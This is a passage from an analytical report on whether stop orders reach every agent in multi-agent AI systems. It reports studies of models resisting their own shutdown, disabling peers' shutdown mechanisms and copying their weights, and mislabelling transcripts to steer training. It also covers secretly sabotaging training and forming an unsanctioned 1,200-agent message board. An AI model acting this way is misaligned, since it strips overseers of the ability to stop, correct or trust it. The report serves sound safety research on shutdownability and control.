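The same gap exists inside a single company if terminating a supervisor leaves its subagents running unseen. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, describes this failure and distinguishes three settings by who governs the agents. If one organisation governs them all, it can reach every orphaned subagent it knows about. If several organisations work under agreed rules, none can stop the others' agents by itself. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. A company can therefore deal with an orphaned W by keeping records of its agents, but it has to rely on its contract with a supplier to get an orphan there stopped.

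OpenAI's multi-agent service is designed so that a subagent can keep running after its parent's turn ends. One code example instructs the root agent to start two subagents and then finish its turn without waiting for them, so that the application can supply the data they need. An operator who sees that the root agent has finished therefore can't conclude that its subagents have stopped running.

An interrupt ends only one agent's turn. To stop a whole branch, an agent would have to list the tree and interrupt each member, and a member that is still active might start another subagent in the meantime. The models are also supposed to do the listing and interrupting, not the application, so an operator using this route depends on a model's cooperation.

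The application has a more reliable control because it executes every call to a tool that the developer has defined, such as a payment function. After a stop, the developer can therefore refuse every payment, whichever agent asks for it. Over ordinary web requests, agents waiting for a tool's result resume only when the application sends the next request, so it can also keep them waiting by not sending one. Neither measure covers tools that OpenAI runs itself, such as web search.

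Zhan and colleagues compared such controls and found that most act either on one agent or on the whole system. A2A cancels single tasks. LangGraph interrupts the whole workflow or reruns it from a saved point. Some research systems cut a suspect agent's future connections. In the study's tests, the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph either contained at most a third of faults or kept at most 16% of the healthy work without redoing it.

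One of their experiments shows why stopping a single agent achieves so little. A planner gave a smart-home assistant a faulty schedule, and the assistant used it to switch a lamp. A separate program controlled other devices correctly. An alert about the schedule came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work:

| Response to the alert | Faulty lamp commands afterwards | Correct commands to other devices |
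|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the planner's faulty output | 13 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future connections | 11 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the planner's output did nothing because the assistant had already read it. Cancelling commands that were waiting to go out would hardly have helped either. Across the researchers' benchmarks, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful commands when the alert came, and the other 75 came from work that hadn't started yet. The researchers' system, Airlock, records which agent has read what and stops only the work that the fault has reached.

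These experiments concern faults, whereas an operator in an emergency may be willing to lose healthy work. Stopping the whole workflow is then the better of the two built-in options, but it reaches only the agents in that workflow. During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, as Zhan and colleagues recount, staff halted the experiments and wiped the software repository that agents had been using as a message board. Nothing prevented newly started agents from doing the same, and within two days they had built another board, which about 1,200 agents used.

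### "We never promised that"

Developers of these tools could reply that nobody guaranteed a stop would prevent every effect. Khan accepts that no framework formally specifies this, and describes the problem as a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get. LangGraph's documentation explains that a step restarts from its beginning, and both protocols openly allow a cancellation to fail.

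Still, the expectation that an approval request pauses the whole workflow is understandable. LangGraph's documentation describes its approval function as a way to "pause graph execution", which suggests that every branch pauses. Khan found no framework whose documentation warns that other branches keep running. A LangGraph maintainer has also filed the lack of a barrier for several simultaneous approvals as an open issue.

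The reply is largely fair as a defence of the developers. Cancelling an unneeded web search saves computing power, and it does no harm if the search finishes anyway. But the reply makes it harder to prove that a chain stops, because the proof for a line of agents relies on a guarantee that each agent will forward the signal and halt. If the software doesn't provide that guarantee, the developer has to add it, either in a wrapper around each agent or through an outside gate such as SoundGate.

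The conditions for a chain to stop compare with present software as follows:

| Condition | What present software provides |
|---|---|
| An agent can receive a stop in every state, even while a tool is running | Partly. Three of the Python frameworks cleanly cancelled tools written as coroutines, but not tools that block a thread. |
| An agent forwards the stop to its subagents | Not required by the cancellation rules of A2A or the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI's interrupt covers one agent. |
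| Each agent halts by a deadline | Neither protocol's cancellation rules set one. |
| No action takes effect after the stop | All six frameworks that Khan tested let an action through after a cancellation. |
| Others can distinguish a deliberate halt from a crash | Partly. A2A has separate "cancelled" and "failed" states. An ordinary cancellation in the Model Context Protocol gets no reply. |
| Every effect passes a check that the agents can't avoid | Not by default. With OpenAI's service, the developer can add a check for the tools that the application executes. |
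| The operator can find out when all work has ended | Only in part. A2A reports the state of a task, but not of work delegated further. OpenAI's list covers the agents in the tree, but not a payment queue. |
| Agents that are still learning can tell when another has been interrupted | Partly. OpenAI's agents can list one another's statuses. An A2A client can see only the tasks it has permission to see. |

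## Whether agents will pass on a stop that they could withhold

If neither the protocol nor a wrapper forwards a stop, the model has to forward it. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, the models do the interrupting, so an operator who wants to stop W may have to ask O to pass the order on. O could halt promptly on its own stop signal and still withhold W's. The derivation for a line of agents would then fail at its second step, even if W would have stopped when told to.

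### Two agents with one supervisor

The *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows when an agent has a reason to let a human overrule it. The agent wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or let the human decide.

Suppose the agent thinks its action is worth +10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always decides correctly, asking is worth 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. If the human is right only with probability *p*, asking is worth

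6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4,

which is more than 2 only if *p* is above 0.6. The agent therefore defers if it is unsure enough and trusts the human enough.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extend the game to two agents. Each can choose action α, choose action β or ask the human. The human isn't a strategic player, and simply picks the best option left open with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise. The pair counts as corrigible if the only Nash equilibrium is for both to ask. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.)

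The agents don't know which of two games they are playing. In one case they are industrial robots that have to divide up two resources, and both receive the same payoff:

| Choices | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose α | 3 | 3 |
| First chooses α, second β | 4 | 1 |
| First chooses β, second α | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose β | 2 | 2 |

In each game, each robot has one best choice whatever the other does. Dable-Heath and colleagues call such games *monotone*. If the two games are equally likely, both robots get 3 by choosing α and an average of 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p by asking, so asking is better if *p* is above 2/3. The other combinations give the same threshold, so both robots ask above it and neither asks below it.

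Agents might think they could be in a *harmonic* game, such as rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends entirely on what the other player does. They are then unsure whether their interests conflict, and under some of these beliefs, an agent asks less often as the human becomes more reliable. Both agents still ask under some conditions, but a company can't assume that a better supervisor will make a group of agents more willing to accept supervision.

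In another version, only one agent has to defer. This *defender* faces an adversary and can ask a human who has already seen the adversary's move. Let G be the average amount the defender would gain by switching from α to β in the cases where β is better, multiplied by the probability of those cases. Let L be the same for switching from β to α. The main theorem then reduces to two conditions for asking:

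pG > (1 − p)L and pL > (1 − p)G.

If the human is always right (*p* = 1), the defender strictly prefers to ask whenever there is real doubt about which action is better, because G and L are then both above zero. At *p* = 1/2 the conditions contradict each other, so the defender never strictly prefers to ask. If G is 1 and L is 3, the defender strictly prefers to ask only if the human is right more than three-quarters of the time. This version suits a company that can design its own agent but not the supplier's.

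Dable-Heath and colleagues suspect that agents which learn from the human's answers will eventually stop asking, because an imperfect human's answers become less useful as the agents grow more certain. Their model also omits the case that matters most for a chain, in which one agent holds a stop order meant for the other, since each agent asks only about its own action.

### A partner worth keeping

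Suppose O can get ten invoices paid if W keeps running and two if W stops, and the operator sends O a stop for W alone. If O's goal is to get invoices paid, forwarding the stop would result in eight fewer being paid.

Making O indifferent to its own shutdown doesn't change this. The utility indifference that Carey examined compensates an agent for being switched off, but here O stays on and loses a helper without compensation. If the stop covers both agents, the result depends on how the designer wrote the goal. If O's score is fixed once it halts, O has no reason either to withhold the signal or to forward it. If O's goal counts invoices paid by anyone, O does better by halting without forwarding the signal, so that W keeps working.

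A theorem by Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, generalizes the point. Suppose an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen without a press will reliably try to prevent one. Thornley is writing about a button that shuts down the agent itself, but the reasoning only compares what follows a press with what follows without one, so it seems to apply equally to O and a button that stops W.

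The sixth assumption, that the agent cares only about what results and not about whether it tampered with the button, is the easiest to doubt. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. An O like that would prefer to keep W running *until* someone orders a stop. In a chain, O also has to respond this way to orders about other agents, but a designer could easily train it to do so only for orders about O itself.

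The designer could instead compensate O for losing W, which would take eight in this example. Hudson's recursive method makes a comparable adjustment, but only for an agent's descendants.

### Tests of a model's own shutdown

The best-known experiments on resistance to shutdown come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. As Thorstad recounts, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

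Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main job. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared in three models when the team explained that a more capable system would wipe out and replace them. This is evidence against a drive to survive, which should have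 made them resist more.

Clear instructions don't always work, however. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance in a model that controlled a physical robot, and in simulated trials explicit instructions reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. The instructions also covered only the model's own shutdown. One prompt, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, ordered the model to "allow yourself to be shut down". O could fully obey that order without passing the stop on to W.

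The low rates of non-compliance that Biyani and colleagues measured in October 2026 suggest that more recent models mostly comply once a request reaches them. But they point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would score as fully compliant. An O that answered correctly about its own shutdown but withheld the request to shut down W would also score as fully compliant. Their tests also used only goals supplied in the prompt, and an agent that had acquired a bad goal in training might resist more.

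### Tests of another model's shutdown

Potter and colleagues, at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, tested in spring 2026 whether models would protect one another, a behaviour they call *peer preservation*. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes the experiments. The researchers set seven models to work at a fictional company, where each could read a record of its past dealings with another agent, its peer. In the friendliest version, the two had cooperated almost perfectly through 47 rounds of trust games. Each model then received an ordinary task that, done faithfully, would end with the peer's shutdown:

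- Grade the peer's work or finances, where a low grade means shutdown.
- Grade the peer with access to the setting that controls shutdowns.
- Grade the peer and, if it fails, shut it down.
- Clear a server that holds the peer's model weights.

All seven models protected their peers to some degree without being instructed to. When the peer was friendly, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights to safety in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often.

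The third task most closely resembles passing on a stop, because the model holds the command that would halt another agent. But the main measure reveals little about how often models withheld that command. The supplement to the group's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models in defiance of user instructions*, defines the measure as the rate at which a model failed to give the command when it believed nobody was watching, minus the rate when it believed someone was. A model that withheld the command every time, whether or not it believed it was being watched, would therefore score zero.

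A side result is probably the most important for whether shutdownability survives when agents are chained together. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its *own* shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it knew of no peer and in 31% when it knew of one, so a developer who tested it alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

### How well the results hold up

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, reran the main experiments on five models and also found, in most scenarios, that models protected a peer more when they had a better relationship with it. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different numbers when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model in the meantime. Operators therefore can't count on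 the 99.7% rate holding for any model they can use today.

The replication added a control that replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, and kept the rest of the history the same. Across four models, the degree of protection did not differ significantly between the AI peer and the human. So a general reluctance to harm a colleague probably describes the behavior better than "loyalty to other AIs" does. Either motive is a problem for an operator, because a stop that O withholds does not reach W.

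Other factors showed no simple pattern. Larger models in the Qwen 3.5 family mostly protected peers less than smaller ones did. More reasoning raised the rate of peer protection for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

The wording of the original tasks is open to criticism. In one scenario, the notice instructed the model to clear a disk before a server closed, but did not state that the weights were unwanted. A careful human administrator might have saved a copy too. In another, the company policy described a setting that turned shutdowns off, but did not forbid changing it. The follow-up adds explicit rules on both points. It also compares the peer's weights with a customer database of similar size, to check whether models preserve anything that looks valuable.

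As Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn, the prompts didn't stress the importance of finishing the task, which earlier work had identified as a cause of self-preservation. But the standard prompt did tell the models to keep working until there was nothing left to do, and that they needed no permission and could not ask for clarification. An agent with doubts about a shutdown ought to raise them with the operator and wait for an answer, but these models could only object or refuse without waiting, if they didn't comply.

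### Newer models as judges of other models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment on newer models. A judge model reads a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an operator's order on ethical grounds. The judge must label the transcript compliant or non-compliant, and "non-compliant" is plainly correct. In the standard version, the prompt adds that training will use the non-compliant transcripts to discourage such behaviour. In the reversed version, training will instead discourage whatever the judge labels compliant.

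The table gives the share of wrong labels, from 90 calls for each model and version:

| Judge | Standard | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts are the same in both columns, so the difference must come from what the judge expects its label to do. Judges from other companies rarely mislabelled transcripts in the standard version (between 1.1% and 14.4% for four of them). But the researchers picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so this doesn't show that the other companies' judges are more reliable in general.

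A stricter definition of "compliant" cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mainly because the model then declined to give a label. When the researchers kept the looser definition but added an explicit option to decline, several Claude judges still gave wrong labels. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 26.7%.

A chain often depends on one agent to report that another needs correcting, and here the report changed depending on its expected consequences. The report was a label, not a stop signal, but if O has to tell the operator that W is misbehaving before anyone will order a stop, O can prevent the stop by not reporting W, without disobeying any stop order.

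### Confusion, goals or role-play?

Three explanations are in play, and they have different implications for a chain.

If the models are merely confused about which instruction takes priority, the remedy is cheap. The developer writes into every agent's prompt that a stop for any agent overrides the task and must go on to its subagents. The DeepMind results support this reading for a model's own shutdown. It does less well with peers. In the replication, Kimi K2.5's written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions, and gave a justification, in 99% of the runs where it protected a peer. (A small language model did the classifying, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

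A learned habit of finishing tasks explains why models kept solving maths problems after a warning, but it explains peer preservation poorly, because saving the peer was not part of the task and usually meant doing the task badly. Still, the company with the invoices should worry most about this explanation. O depends on W to get its work done, so a habit of finishing tasks would be enough to make O withhold a stop, even if friendship and fiction played no part.

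It is harder to tell whether the models were role-playing. A fictional company, a trusted partner and an impending shutdown make a familiar story, and a model might continue it the way such stories usually go. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently rescued weights when it ran in Gemini CLI, software that real developers use, but the company and the files were still invented. In 16 runs with such software, agents inspected the supposed weights and found a file made almost entirely of zeros. The researchers noticed no major change in the agents' behaviour as a result.

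In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, an operator orders training that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the training in 7 of the 12 runs in which its output expressed suspicion that this was a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but if the model sabotaged the training only because it suspected a test, one might expect a larger gap.

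I suspect the cause is a mixture of the three explanations, in proportions that vary by model. Potter's group lists role-play among several possible causes and doesn't claim to know which is right. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) notes that the group defines peer preservation only by what models do and makes no claim about real social motives. That definition is sensible for an operator, who needs the signal to arrive whatever the motive. None of the three explanations guarantees that O will forward *every* stop, so it is better to have the wrapper do it.

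### A message board that wasn't in the design

Even a willing agent can forward a stop only to agents it knows it should reach, and the designer's diagram may not list all of them. For example, the agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had been set up by OpenAI to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), but about 1,200 of them came to share a message board, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes as unsanctioned.

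The design included no communication links between these agents, but a board that all 1,200 can read and write to connects as many as 719,400 pairs. An operator who relied on the design would have had no reason to send a stop from one agent to another, or to check whether one agent's work had passed to the next.

The incident is evidence that the real graph can differ from the designed one, but it didn't test shutdown, so we can't infer from it whether these agents would have forwarded a stop. Redwood Research, whose researcher took part, says the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack.

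### When someone else takes over the work

Even if every agent forwards every stop, the work may continue if others take it up. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that some processes among many agents depend very little on which agent does which part. Wars and economies are examples. Critch worries that such a process could lead to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than particular agents do.

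On a small scale, it might look like this:

1. Finance stops O, and O, R and W all halt.
2. The invoices are still due, so a manager passes them to purchasing's orchestrator, B.
3. Someone stops B, and B's subagents halt too.
4. The manager hires an outside service, whose agents pay the invoices.

No agent resisted or shielded another, and no supervisor program restarted workers, but the demand for paid invoices had the same effect as such a program would have had. A test of any one of these agents or chains would have found it shutdownable.

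Critch's argument rests on imagined scenarios, not measurements. It has limited force inside one company, because management can withdraw all permission to pay the invoices, and then no replacement agent has authority to pay them, whoever hires it. Across companies, there may be nobody with that power. If ten firms sell the same service and a regulator stops one, its customers can move to the other nine, whose agents still have valid authority. Ending the process would take an order that binds all ten firms, or a change in what the customers want.
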